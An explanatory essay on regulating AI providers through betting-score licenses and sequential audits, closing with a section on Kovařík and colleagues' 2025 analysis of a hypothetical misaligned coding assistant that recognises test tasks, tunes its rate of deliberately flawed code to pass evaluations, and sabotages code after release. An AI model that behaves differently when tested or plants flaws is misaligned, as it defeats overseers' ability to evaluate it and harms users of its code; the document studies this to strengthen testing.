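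This works well only if the stake suits the model's harm rate. A model with a 0.5% harm rate is compliant, but with a 90% stake its score shrinks in the long run, because harmful answers come too often for the gains between them to offset the losses. With a 50% stake, its score would reach 100 after about 3,000 prompts on average. A provider that doesn't know its harm rate can start with a small stake and adjust it as answers come in. The proof still holds as long as each bet depends only on earlier answers.

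### Paying stage by stage

Free stopping also affects what the provider pays, because a non-compliant provider that pays prompt by prompt can quit early and save most of the fee. Bates and colleagues solve this problem with a license that grows with each payment. The license starts at zero, and each stage has three steps:

1. The provider may use up part of its license by earning that amount from sales. It may also leave.
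2. If it continues, it pays the cost of the stage, and the regulator adds the same amount to the license.
3. The provider chooses an e-value for the stage and collects the data. The resulting score multiplies the whole license.

Suppose a stage has 100 prompts and costs $200,000, and the provider stakes 90% on each answer. A clean stage, with no harmful answers, multiplies the license by 2.47, so the first $200,000 becomes about $494,000. The second payment raises this to $694,000, and a second clean stage raises it to $1.7 million. With one harmful answer in the second stage, it would be about $170,000. Five clean stages produce a license of $30.7 million. A provider that had paid the whole $1 million at the start would have $92.3 million after the same answers, because all its money would have been at stake from the first prompt. But a provider that pays by stages can leave after a bad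 start without paying for the rest.

The provider's net profit is its remaining license plus its earnings so far, minus its payments. Each payment increases the license by the amount paid, and for a non-compliant product the multiplication can't raise the license on average. The net profit therefore starts at zero and never rises on average, however the provider chooses to pay, sell or stop. Quitting early still saves fees, but it now reduces the average license by the same amount.

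Conversely, if any stage offered a score that wasn't an e-value, some non-compliant provider could run that stage alone and expect a profit. Bates and colleagues write that their scheme covers every incentive-aligned arrangement of this sequential kind that the provider is free to leave.

When a test has several rounds, an all-or-nothing license is no longer the best choice for a provider that cares only about expected profit. Bates and colleagues show this with an effective drug whose results are normally distributed with a mean of 1.645 and a standard deviation of 1, compared with a mean of 0 for a useless drug. The company can buy up to five measurements, which cost 0.1 each. Suppose the market is worth 1 and only one measurement is left. These distributions imply an expected final profit of 0.54 for a company with no license, 0.77 with a license of 0.2, and 0.85 with a license of 0.4.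 Because the first 0.2 of license adds more profit than the second, the company does better to keep a moderate license after a moderate result than to risk everything in the first round.

Bates and colleagues found the company's best plan by working backwards from the last round. They compared this company with two single-round companies, one that paid 0.1 for a single measurement and one that paid 0.5 for five times as much data. The multi-round company and the one that paid 0.5 both almost always reached the maximum license, but the multi-round company usually stopped before the fifth round and so paid less. Across a range of drug effects, its profit was similar to or higher than those of the single-round companies. The simulation assumes that the company knows its drug's exact effect, which it needs to calculate the best bets.

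### Audits by betting

Singh and colleagues, who use betting scores for their own AI licenses, describe testing by betting as the backbone of recent methods for auditing machine-learning models, language-model providers and AI agents. In the audits described here, the auditor bets against the provider. The null hypothesis is that the system is compliant, and a high score is evidence of a violation. The burden of proof is therefore on the auditor, and a low score doesn't show that the provider is compliant.

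*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, which tests whether a model treats two groups of people equally. At each step the auditor receives one prediction for each group, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies a running score by 1 plus λ times the difference between them. If the model is fair, the difference averages zero. An algorithm sets each λ from the earlier predictions, so the auditor doesn't need to guess the size or direction of any unfairness. The average time to detection grows roughly with 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the groups, so halving the gap requires about four times as much data.

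An auditor who wants to tolerate a small gap, ε, splits her capital between two games, one betting that the first group's average is more than ε above the second's and the other betting that it is more than ε below. She reports a violation if either game multiplies its share by 2/α.

The researchers tried the method on models trained with data on credit defaults, the US census and health insurance, and compared it with a standard test repeated after each new batch of data. Without correction, the repeated test raised far too many false alarms. Halving its significance level with each batch fixed this but made the test slow. At a given rate of false alarms, the betting test almost always found unfairness sooner. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The corrected test then sometimes exceeded its intended error rate, because it assumes that the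 data don't change over time, while the betting test's guarantee still held.

An auditor whose budget runs out can make a single random draw to end the test. If the score is 50 and the target is 100, she may report a violation with probability 50%, and the overall error rate still stays within α. If a regulator used the same rule for approvals, a provider with 300 clean answers (a score of 15.1) would have a 15% chance of passing at the 1% level. A provider that failed must not be allowed to continue the test or draw again.

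Before their refund scheme for drug trials, Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez proposed using a betting score to check the bills of AI companies, in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025). Many companies charge by the token, a word or piece of a word that the model produces, but the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. A company could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one, and the customer would see the same word. The proposed auditor has access to the model's probabilities for each next token. For every answer, she estimates how many tokens the model would use on average to write that exact text, and subtracts the estimate from the number billed. The difference, E, averages zero for an honest company, and the auditor multiplies her score by 1 + λE.

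Here E has no obvious lower limit, so an honest company's low count could make the multiplier negative if λ were too large. Velasco and colleagues therefore simulated 400 honest bills with separate prompts and set λ at 90% of the largest value that kept every multiplier positive. This gave a λ of 0.07 for models from the Llama family, 0.13 for Ministral and 0.19 for Gemma. This method makes a negative multiplier unlikely but not impossible. None occurred in the experiments.

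They then ran 150 audits of an honest provider for each of the three models, with up to 100 answers per audit and a threshold of 20 (α = 5%). No audit reached the threshold, so by the rule of three the false-alarm rate is below about 2% for each model. When a simulated provider added up to three tokens to each answer, the auditor caught it within about 70 answers. Larger overcharges took fewer answers to detect, while a provider that added tokens only when the result looked plausible was caught at less predictable times.

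The experiments used small open models and invented forms of cheating, and no real company took part. With a fixed bet λ, the paper's claim that the test always detects cheating holds only if the overcharge is large enough compared with the noise in E, for the same reason that the model at 0.5% fails with a 90% stake. The auditor can use old bills that customers have saved, so a company that stops overcharging when the audit begins may still be caught.

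### Licenses that change after release

A regulator can also keep updating a score after approval. *Avoiding the Tragedy of the Commons in AI Regulation via Dynamic Licensing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes this for a market in which private regulators compete to supervise AI companies. Competition could tempt those regulators to lower their standards. The proposed licenses change with the outcomes people experience once a model is in use, and testing by betting turns those outcomes into a signal for enforcement. The paper argues that this can separate models that meet the public's welfare requirements from those that violate them, even when harms are hard to define and measure in advance.

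To monitor a released model with the prompt test, the regulator could check a random sample of its answers, now betting that they will be harmful. The score starts at 1. Each harmful answer doubles it, and each harmless one multiplies it by about 0.99. If the score reaches 100, the provider loses its license. If a model's rate of harmful answers stays at or below 1%, the chance of it ever losing its license this way is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. A model with a 2% rate loses it after roughly 1,250 sampled answers on average.

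But a long good record can delay enforcement. After 1,000 clean answers, the score has fallen to about 0.00004. If the model then deteriorates to 2%, the regulator needs nearly 3,900 more answers on average. She could start a new score at regular intervals, but each new score adds a chance of up to 1% that a compliant model loses its license by bad luck.

### What the provider must still declare

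The guarantee applies to a score whose starting point has been declared. If a provider starts 100 separate runs with a model at 1% and reports only the best, it has about a 63% chance of showing a score of 100. If the regulator can see every run, she can average the scores, and the average is itself an e-value. One score of 100 and 99 scores near zero average about 1, which is no evidence of compliance. But she cannot detect hidden runs from this calculation.

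Choosing a test's starting point after seeing the results has a similar effect. A model that fails on 1% of answers needs about 16,600 answers on average to produce 509 clean ones in a row. A provider that presents only this stretch as a complete test gets a score above 100, even though the score for the full record may be close to zero.

The provider must also commit to each bet before it knows the model's answer. If it could choose λ afterwards, it would claim to have staked everything on each harmless answer and nothing on each harmful one, so the score would never fall. Even a model that gave harmful answers half the time would reach a score of 100 after about 918 prompts. A provider with a copy of the test prompts can do much the same by trying each one privately before betting.

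Step 1 of the proof requires the chance of harm to be at least 1% at every prompt, whatever the earlier answers were. Families of similar prompts break this condition. With the earlier families of ten and correlation of 0.1, a model that answers harmfully 1% of the time gives 509 clean answers in a row 2.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% if the prompts were independent. The test is meant to limit this chance to 1%, so the guarantee fails. The regulator can restore it by placing one bet on each family, with h as the share of harmless answers in that family. A clean family then counts no more than a single clean answer did before, so reaching 100 without a harmful answer takes 509 families, or 5,090 prompts. Drawing only one prompt from each family would reduce this to 509 prompts.

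If the provider updates its model during the test, the regulator must decide how to restate the null hypothesis. Chugg and colleagues restate theirs as "the model is fair at every step", and they guarantee detection only if a gap between the groups opens and stays open. A model that is unfair for a few weeks and then fair again may go undetected. For a provider seeking approval, the corresponding null hypothesis is that the model was non-compliant throughout the test. A score of 100 is evidence against that hypothesis, but the model could have reached it with a harm rate of 0.1% before an update raised the rate to 2%. The regulator would therefore have to tie each license to one version of the model and restart the score at 1 after every update.

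## Which requirements on AI providers can be enforced by tests, 2026

The 300-prompt test enforces one limit on one rate. A regulator may also want an AI model to meet several limits at once, or to work equally well for different groups of people. In a March 2026 paper, revised that July, Singh and colleagues asked which of these requirements a regulator can enforce with licenses. Their answer depends on whether a provider can mix several non-compliant models into a compliant one.

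### A perfect market outcome

The regulator in the model sees only evidence about an AI system, such as whether an answer was harmful or how large an error was. Each system has an evidence distribution, which gives the probability of every possible result. The requirement classifies each distribution as compliant or non-compliant, so two systems with the same distribution are either both compliant or both non-compliant, even if they work differently inside.

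As in the contracts of Bates and colleagues, the provider knows its own product, pays C and chooses a license, which here pays at most R. Singh and colleagues want the menu to have two properties:

- Obedience: the menu is incentive-aligned, so no license is worth more than C, on average, to any non-compliant provider.
- Feasibility: every compliant provider can find at least one license that is worth more than C to it, on average.

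Feasibility is the added requirement, and a menu of worthless licenses does not meet it. A menu with both properties produces what Singh and colleagues call a perfect market outcome, in which every compliant provider enters and every non-compliant one stays out. The outcome is perfect only in this sense, since a compliant provider can still fail the test by chance, and an expected profit of one dollar is enough reason to enter.

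### Why mixtures decide the matter

The paper's central theorem is that a menu with a perfect market outcome exists exactly when the non-compliant distributions form a credal set. Such a set is convex, meaning it contains every mixture of its members, and closed, meaning it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

To see why the set has to be credal, take any menu and consider which providers stay out:

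1. A provider stays out if no license is worth more than C to it, on average.
2. If this is true of two distributions, it is also true of any mixture of them, because a license's average value for the mixture lies between its values for the two parts.
3. It is also true of any distribution that those who stay out can approach as closely as they like, because a license's average value changes smoothly with the distribution.
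4. So the distributions that stay out always form a credal set. In a perfect market outcome they are exactly the non-compliant ones.

The other half of the proof builds a menu. Take any compliant distribution Q. A standard result in geometry, the Hahn–Banach theorem, says that a flat boundary separates Q from any closed convex set that doesn't contain it. In this case the boundary is a score h for each test result. Its average under Q, μ_Q, is higher than μ₀, the highest average that any non-compliant distribution can reach. The regulator turns the score into a license that pays

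C + a(h − μ₀),

with a positive number a small enough to keep every payment between 0 and R. A non-compliant provider receives at most C on average, and the provider with distribution Q receives C + a(μ_Q − μ₀), which is more than C. The menu contains one such license for every compliant distribution.

For a test with one prompt and a 1% limit on harmful answers, h can be 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one, so μ₀ is 0.99. If C is $1 million, the regulator can pay about $1,010,000 for a harmless answer and nothing for a harmful one. A provider whose model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time expects a profit of about $9,000. One answer is almost no evidence that a model is within the limit, but the license still meets the definition of feasibility.

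The condition that the set be closed concerns products exactly at the limit. If the rule allows harm rates of "at most 1%", a model at exactly 1% complies. But any license that was profitable for its provider would also be profitable for some provider whose model was slightly above 1%, so the rule has to say "below 1%".

Convexity matters more in practice. Many requirements set a minimum for some measure of quality. By the theorem, a regulator can enforce every possible minimum only if the measure is quasi-convex, meaning that a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two parts. (The measure must also satisfy a technical condition about limits.) The table applies this to five requirements.

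| Requirement | Two models that fail | Even mixture of the two | Enforceable under the theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate below 1% | 1% and 3% | 2%, fails | Yes |
| Accuracy above 80% in at least one of two groups | (70%, 80%) and (80%, 70%) | (75%, 75%), fails | Yes |
| Two harm rates both below 10% | (12%, 2%) and (2%, 12%) | (7%, 7%), passes | No |
| Accuracy above 80% in both of two groups | (95%, 75%) and (75%, 95%) | (85%, 85%), passes | No |
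| Approval rates of two groups less than 10 points apart | 20 points in favour of one group, 20 in favour of the other | 0 points, passes | No |

Tests can enforce a limit on any average, and they can enforce a rule that a provider can satisfy in either of two ways. Rules that join several conditions with "and" cause trouble, because a model fails if it breaks any one condition, and two models that break different conditions can compensate for each other.

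### A checklist with two limits

Suppose a checklist requires that fewer than 10% of a model's answers contain dangerous instructions and that fewer than 10% reveal private data. One model gives dangerous instructions in 12% of its answers and reveals private data in 2%. Another has these rates reversed, so neither model complies. A provider that owns both can use a router to send each query to one of them at random, with equal probability. The combined system has a rate of 7% for each behavior, so it meets both limits.

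Suppose a license based on a single answer is worth $0.9 million on average to the provider of the first model and $1 million to the provider of the second. It is then worth $0.95 million to the provider with the router, and a fee of $1 million keeps all three out. To bring in the provider with the router, the regulator has to offer a license worth more than $1 million to that provider, and any such license is also worth more than $1 million to at least one of the other two. The regulator must therefore either exclude a compliant system or admit a non-compliant one.

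Singh and colleagues describe a mixture of this kind as bypassing the regulation. This is hard to reconcile with their own definitions, under which the requirement applies to the evidence distribution and the mixture satisfies it. Each user who sends a query to the combined system faces a 7% chance of either harm. Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues (2017) present the same fact as an advantage in *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making*. They find that when decisions are made by a randomly chosen member of a group of classifiers (programs that sort people or things into categories), the outcomes can be fair even if the classifiers are unfair.

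On the other hand, the router hasn't made any answer safer. If no answer does both kinds of harm, 14% of answers are harmful, both for each model and for the combined system. The provider has only spread the harm more evenly over the two categories. But a checklist that limits each category separately doesn't hold the total below the sum of those limits, and a single model with 7% in each category would pass with just as many harmful answers. If the regulator objects to 14%, it should limit the total.

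How the provider mixes the models also matters. If the router sends all of one hospital's queries to the first model, that hospital gets dangerous instructions in 12% of answers, even though the average over all customers is 7%. A test on randomly drawn queries won't detect this unless the regulator sets a limit for each customer. Routing each query at random is therefore better described as complying with a rule that may be badly written, while routing by customer can hide a violation. Requiring every component model to comply would forbid both kinds of routing, but the regulator can't enforce that requirement by looking at outputs, because the router's answers have the same distribution as those of a single model at (7%, 7%).

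### Forbidding the mixtures too

A regulator that does want to exclude such systems can extend the prohibition to every mixture of non-compliant distributions. The prohibited set is then the convex hull of those distributions, and adding its limit points makes it a credal set, so the theorem applies. Singh and colleagues call this conservative regulation.

For the checklist, the extended rule requires that fewer than 10% of answers contain either harm. Suppose a single model gives dangerous instructions in 6% of its answers and reveals private data in another 5%, with no answer doing both. It satisfies the original checklist, but 11% of its answers are harmful. A provider could produce the same distribution of answers by sending six-elevenths of its queries to a model that gives dangerous instructions 11% of the time and never reveals private data, and the rest to a model that reveals private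 data 11% of the time and never gives dangerous instructions. Both of these models are non-compliant, so the extended rule also forbids the single model, even though its provider did not mix models.

If the two harms never occur in the same answer, the extended rule excludes half of the combinations of rates that the checklist allows. For example, it excludes a model with rates of 5% and 5% but allows one with rates of 9% and 0.5%. The more often the harms occur together, the fewer combinations the rule excludes, and if they always occurred together, it would exclude none.

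The regulator can instead replace the requirement with a related, enforceable one. Singh and colleagues suggest using a weighted average of the groups' accuracies in place of the accuracy in the worst group. This errs in the other direction, by admitting models that fail the original requirement. With equal weights, a model with 99% accuracy for one group and 71% for another averages 85%. For the checklist, a limit of 20% on answers with either harm would admit every compliant model, but also a model with one harm in 18% of its answers and the other in 1%.

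### More than one observation

The theorem allows a provider to have any distribution over the evidence. That is reasonable when the evidence is one answer, but when it is a series of independent answers from one system, most distributions over the series can't occur, and the impossibility result may no longer hold. A short calculation with coins, which isn't in the paper, shows this.

Suppose the regulator forbids coins that land heads 20% or 80% of the time and allows a fair coin. An even mixture of the forbidden coins lands heads half the time, so any license based on one toss that attracts the owner of the fair coin also attracts the owner of a forbidden one. With two tosses, the regulator can check whether the results differ, which happens 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8) for either forbidden coin and 50% of the time for the fair one. A license that pays $3.125 million if the tosses differ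 is worth exactly $1 million to the owner of a forbidden coin and about $1.56 million to the owner of the fair one. With a fee of $1 million, this license produces a perfect market outcome, even though the forbidden set isn't convex.

A provider can try to get round this license by mixing the forbidden coins:

| How the provider uses the two forbidden coins | Chance that the tosses differ | Average value of the license |
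|---|---|---|
| Chooses one at random and tosses it twice | 32% | $1.0 million |
| Chooses again at random before each toss | 50% | $1.56 million |
| Tosses one, then the other | 68% | $2.1 million |

The first provider gains nothing. The second has in effect built a fair coin, and no test of the tosses could distinguish it from a real one. The third makes more than the owner of the fair coin, because its tosses aren't drawn from the same distribution. The license is safe only if each toss comes from the same source and doesn't depend on the others.

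This agrees with a theorem Kraft proved in 1955, which is a starting point for *On the existence of powerful p-values and e-values for composite hypotheses* (Zhang, Ramdas and Wang, 2023). Under a mild technical condition, a test can tell two sets of distributions apart by a given margin exactly when their convex hulls are at least that far apart. Zhang and colleagues point out that one "data point" in such results may be a whole sample. The relevant mixtures are then of whole samples, such as the one in the table's first row, and the fair coin isn't among them.

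The same reasoning makes the checklist enforceable. Suppose the regulator draws 1,000 queries and passes a system if at most 83 answers contain dangerous instructions and at most 83 reveal private data. The non-compliant model with the best chance, at 10% and 0%, passes about 4% of the time. The models at 12% and 2% almost never pass. A system at 7% and 7% passes about 90% of the time, whether it is one model or two models behind a router. With a fee of $1 million and a reward of $20 million, no non-compliant provider can expect a profit, while the provider at 7% and 7% expects about $17 million. Compliant providers closer to the limits need a longer test, because a system at 9.9% and 9.9% passes this one much less than 1% of the time, so its provider would not take it.

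### Three forbidden distributions

The first of the paper's three experiments uses a test with three possible outcomes. The regulator prohibits three distributions, (35%, 35%, 30%), (35%, 30%, 35%) and (30%, 35%, 35%). The provider picks one of these at random for each observation, so each outcome has an overall probability of one third. Singh and colleagues compare a "naive" regulator, which tests only against the three listed distributions, with one that tests against all their mixtures.

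The naive regulator's license depends on a likelihood ratio, the probability of the data under the provider's distribution divided by their highest probability under any of the three forbidden distributions. The result depends heavily on when the regulator picks the highest probability. If it picks separately for each observation, the denominator would always be 0.35, because every outcome has a probability of 35% under two of the forbidden distributions. Each observation would then multiply the license by 0.333/0.35, or about 0.952, so the license would shrink steadily and the provider would get nothing.

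If the regulator first calculates the probability of the whole sequence under each forbidden distribution and then picks the highest, the ratio is

0.952ⁿ × 1.167ᵐ,

where n is the number of observations and m is the count of the rarest outcome. After 3,000 observations, m averages about 973, which gives a ratio of about 39. After 5,000 it is about 2,000. The license grows, as it did in the experiment. The other regulator never pays more than the fee, because the provider's distribution is itself one of the mixtures, and its ratio to itself is always 1.

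Singh and colleagues conclude that a prohibition must cover the mixtures to withstand strategic providers. But the naive license still deters anyone who uses a single forbidden distribution, because the license's average for each of those distributions is at most the fee. It admits a provider whose distribution isn't on the list, so the experiment shows a failure only if the regulator also meant to forbid the mixture but left it off the list.

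### Turning tests into licenses

The Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees that suitable licenses exist but doesn't give practical ones. Singh and colleagues therefore build obedient licenses from ordinary tests at Tetenov's level, C/R. If every compliant distribution passes at least one of the regulator's tests with a probability above C/R, the menu of licenses is also feasible and produces a perfect market outcome.

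For a limit on one harm rate, a single test is enough for all providers. If the fee is $1 million and the reward is $20.4 million, the ratio of fee to reward (C/R) is 4.9%, the same as the level of the 300-prompt test. Even a model with a 0.9% harm rate passes 6.6% of the time, so its provider expects a profit of about $350,000.

For evidence that arrives over time, the paper uses likelihood ratios. The provider declares a distribution, and the license is C times the likelihood ratio of that declaration to a non-compliant distribution P*, up to the cap R. P* is difficult to choose. Singh and colleagues define it as the non-compliant distribution most similar to the provider's true one, which the regulator doesn't know. Their proof of obedience assumes that if a provider is non-compliant, P* is that provider's own distribution. The regulator could ensure this only if it already knew what the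 test is meant to find out.

If the regulator sets P* too high, a non-compliant provider can profit from taking the test. Suppose the requirement is a harm rate below 1%, the provider's true rate is exactly 1%, and it declares 0.1%. If the regulator mistakenly sets P* at 5%, each harmless answer multiplies the license's value by 0.999/0.95, or about 1.05. With a fee of $1 million and a cap of $100 million, the license is worth about $48 million on average after 300 prompts.

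The remedy is to choose the non-compliant distribution most similar to the declared one. If the provider declares 0.1%, that distribution is 1%, which gives the sliding license, worth $1 million on average to the same provider. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, prove that this works for any null hypothesis and any stated alternative. The ratio of the alternative to its "projection" onto the null hypothesis is a valid e-value, and it has the highest average logarithm of any e-value if the alternative is true. The projection is the most similar distribution in the null hypothesis whenever one exists, and *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) uses it as the sole representative of the null hypothesis. With this correction, the menu is obedient whatever the provider declares. The other half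 of Singh and colleagues' proof is unaffected, because a compliant provider can declare its true distribution.

### Birds on the wrong background

The paper's second experiment applies likelihood-ratio licenses to image recognition. It uses the Waterbirds dataset, which contains pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird. A model can therefore do well in training by classifying birds by the background, but it will misclassify a duck in a forest. The regulator wants to keep out models that rely on the background.

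The non-compliant provider trains a standard image network to minimise its average error. The compliant provider trains the same kind of network to minimise its error on the group of images where that error is highest. The regulator defines the non-compliant set as every mixture of the first model's predictions with random guessing. It charges a fee of 15, caps licenses at 250, and uses the first 300 samples to find P*. Averaged over 30 runs, the compliant provider's license grows to the cap, while the other provider's never covers the fee. Almost all the difference comes from images in which the bird and the background don't match. On the easy images, both models agree with the regulator's baseline, and neither gains an advantage.

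This shows that the method can work with real image models, but the regulator had unusually good information because it built the non-compliant set from the same model that it then kept out. Another model that relied on the background in a slightly different way could lie outside that set, and obedience would not cover it. The experiment also does not impose a direct limit on accuracy in the worst group, which the theorem rules out. If the regulator estimates P* from a provider's first 300 samples, the provider has a reason to perform badly on them, because a P* that looks worse than the true model makes the later license grow faster, as in the 5% example.

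### Licenses for fairness

In many cases the regulator can't write down the non-compliant distributions. Singh and colleagues then use a betting score, which only needs a quantity whose average must be above or below some limit. In their third experiment, they use it to test a fairness requirement that a model's rates of positive predictions for two groups differ by less than 60 percentage points. The rate is 10% in one group and 10% plus a gap, Γ (gamma), in the other.

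For each pair of people, one from each group, let Y₀ and Y₁ be 1 for a positive prediction and 0 for a negative one. The pair multiplies the score by

1 + λ(0.6 − |Y₀ − Y₁|),

where λ is the provider's bet. The score grows in the long run only if the two predictions differ less than 60% of the time. But two predictions can differ by chance even when the model treats both groups alike. In the simulation, they differ with probability

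0.1 × (0.9 − Γ) + 0.9 × (0.1 + Γ) = 0.18 + 0.8Γ.

This is below 0.6 only if Γ is below 0.525. Providers with gaps from 52.5 to just under 60 points comply with the requirement but can't profit from the license, however much data they collect. Non-compliant providers can't profit either, so the license is obedient but not feasible.

In the simulation, compliant providers took part only at gaps of 45 points or less. Singh and colleagues say that those at 50 points stayed out because of the bias in the score, but at that gap the predictions differ 58% of the time, which is still below the limit. A better explanation is that the score grows too slowly at 50 points. Even with the best bets, it doubles only about every 840 pairs, compared with about every 94 pairs at 45 points.

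A stricter requirement would make the loss more serious. A limit of 10 points would exclude a perfectly fair model with a positive rate of 10% in both groups, because its predictions differ 18% of the time.

The theorem explains why this kind of score couldn't avoid some loss: the fairness requirement isn't convex, since mixing a model biased towards one group with a model biased towards the other can produce a fair one. Any pattern in which the predictions differ at least 60% of the time could come from mixing two such non-compliant models, so Singh and colleagues' score enforces exactly the convex hull of the requirement.

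If the regulator accepts mixtures that are fair on average, it can avoid this loss with a different score, which the paper doesn't use. The regulator keeps two scores throughout the test. The first is multiplied by 1 + λ(0.6 − (Y₁ − Y₀)) after each pair and grows unless the model favours the second group by 60 points or more. The second uses the same formula with the sign of the difference reversed, so it grows unless the model favours the first group by that much. At the end, the license pays C times the lower score, up to the cap. A non-compliant model favours one group by at least 60 points, so one of its scores averages at most 1, and the license never pays more than C times that score. A provider with a gap of 55 points can now profit, since its lower score doubles about every 170 pairs. Under the 10-point limit, each of the perfectly fair model's scores doubles about every 27 pairs.

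Which score is better depends on whether the regulator is willing to accept a provider that switches between non-compliant models from one pair to the next. Singh and colleagues' score gives such a provider no profit, while the lower of two scores lets it pass if the models' biases cancel out. This difference reflects a general result, cited by Zhang and colleagues, that a test martingale valid for every non-compliant distribution can't grow for a provider whose distribution could arise from switching among them. The lower of two scores can grow because it isn't a test martingale for all non-compliant models together. For each non-compliant model, it only has to stay at or below a test martingale valid for that model. A regulator can also use the lower of two scores for the two-part checklist, with one score for dangerous instructions and another for private data.

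## When the tested system is not the deployed one, 2025 to 2026

The licenses of Singh and colleagues protect users only if a model behaves the same way after approval as it did during the test.

### A safety case and its weak assumption

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that wants to release an AI coding assistant. The company fears that the assistant may be misaligned (pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) and may deliberately write code with security flaws. The company gives it 1,000 test tasks and will release it only if none of the code is flawed. After release, the assistant will carry out 10,000 tasks.

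A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm. A naive safety case for this assistant starts from a 50% chance that it is misaligned. It assumes that a misaligned assistant would write flawed code in 1% of tasks, independently, and that an aligned one never would. A misaligned assistant would then pass a 1,000-task test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. After a clean test, the odds that the assistant is misaligned would be less than 1 in 20,000.

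The arithmetic is correct, but a system that consistently pursues a goal has no reason to keep to a fixed 1%. Kovařík and colleagues therefore let the misaligned assistant choose its own rate. In the simplest version, it gains one point for each piece of flawed code after release and nothing for anything else. The assistant doesn't have to be conscious or have real desires, as long as it behaves as if it were reasoning about the test.

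Suppose first that the assistant can't tell test tasks from real ones, so it must use the same rate, p, for both. It passes with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then gains 10,000p points on average. The product is largest when p is 1/1,001. At that rate, the assistant passes 37% of the time and, if released, writes about ten pieces of flawed code. More tests hardly change the 37%, but they lower the assistant's best rate. With 10,000 tests, it would write only about one piece of flawed code in 10,000 real tasks. If it also valued harmless work after release, even a thousandth as much as flawed code, it would do best never to write flawed code.

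Now suppose that 10% of real tasks contain a sign that could never appear in a test. The assistant's best plan is to write flawed code only when it sees such a sign. It then passes any number of tests and writes flawed code in about 1,000 of the 10,000 real tasks. In this version of the model, this plan is best whenever more than one real task in 1,001 contains such a sign. The reverse case, where many tests contain a sign and real tasks rarely do, is less dangerous. A task without a sign is then probably real, so the assistant misbehaves when it sees none. The company has some chance of catching it, and more tests can raise that chance.

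| Misaligned assistant | Passes 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a clean test | Flawed code in 10,000 real tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rate of 1% | 0.004% | 0.004% | 100 |
| Chooses its rate, can't recognise tests | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Recognises 10% of real tasks | 100% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Always recognises tests | 100% | 50% | 10,000 |

In the last two rows, the clean test gives the company no information. All four rows assume that the company notices every flaw, so an assistant that could disguise its flaws as honest mistakes would pass more easily.

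Kovařík and colleagues want developers to design evaluations that remain reliable even if the system adjusts its behaviour to pass, unless compelling evidence shows that it can't. They recommend writing safety cases as games, because this exposes assumptions such as the fixed 1%. They also call for research on how well models can recognise tests, how to keep test material out of training data, and systems that are easier to evaluate. They stress that their models are only illustrations, so the 37% is not a forecast for any real assistant.

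Kovařík and colleagues also respond to the view that the problem will be easy to solve because companies will make tests indistinguishable from real use or inspect a model's internal workings for signs of deception. They reply that this is speculation about future methods, and that an advanced system might adapt to inspection too. Others argue that testing will stop working for much more capable systems, so research on it creates a false sense of safety. Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for this far from conclusive.

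### Recognition in the 300-prompt test

Let p be the model's harm rate in use and r the share of test prompts that it recognises and answers harmlessly. If it is equally likely to recognise every prompt, its harm rate in the test is p(1 − r). A model that gives harmful answers to 5% of real prompts and recognises 90% of test prompts therefore has a harm rate of 0.5% in the test. Its chance of passing the 300-prompt test is 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 22%, compared with about one in five million if it recognised none of the prompts.

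| Test prompts recognised | Harm rate in the test | Passes with 300 clean answers | Passes with 3,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 1% | 4.9% | under 0.001% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 22% | under 0.001% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 86% | 22% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

If the model recognizes 99% of test prompts, it passes the 300-prompt test more often than an honest model with a harm rate of 0.1%, which passes 74% of the time. Adding prompts makes no difference if the model recognizes all of them.

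If the rule tolerates some harmful answers, a longer test can even help the non-compliant provider, because it gives a more precise estimate of the model's rate in the test, which differs from its rate in deployment. Suppose the regulator uses 10,000 prompts and passes a model with at most 83 harmful answers, which keeps α just under 5%. A model with a rate of 0.5% in the test will average 50 harmful answers and pass almost every time.

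The economic rules have the same weakness. The 459-prompt test, with its $1 million fee and $100 million reward, no longer deters a provider whose model fails on 5% of prompts in use but recognises 90% of test prompts. That provider passes 10% of the time and expects a profit of about $9 million. The sliding license would be worth an average of $3.9 million to the same provider, also for a $1 million fee.

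A regulator that knew an upper limit on r could tighten the test to match. If no model recognises more than 90% of the prompts, a harm rate below 0.1% in the test guarantees a rate below 1% in use. Showing this takes about 3,000 clean answers, and an honest model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass only 5% of the time. If the limit on r were 99%, the test would need about 30,000 clean answers. But estimating r requires observing the model in real use, however many test prompts the regulator runs.

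### Cars, printers and a model that cheated

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test. Their software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched the cars to a low-emission mode. Testing more cars in the same way would only have produced more clean results. Kovařík and colleagues also mention smartphones that speed up during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but rejected them after a software update. HP had set the change to take effect several months after the update, which made it harder to detect.

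People planned the deception in those cases, but deception can also arise without a plan. In one experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to weed out those that reproduced too quickly by measuring reproduction rates at particular times. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly during the measurements and quickly the rest of the time. Training an AI model against a test similarly selects for any behavior that passes it.

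In 2025 Kovařík and colleagues knew of no case in which an AI system had undermined a test on its own and caused significant harm as a result. They described models' scores as not particularly impressive on benchmarks of situational awareness, which measure how well a model understands its own circumstances.

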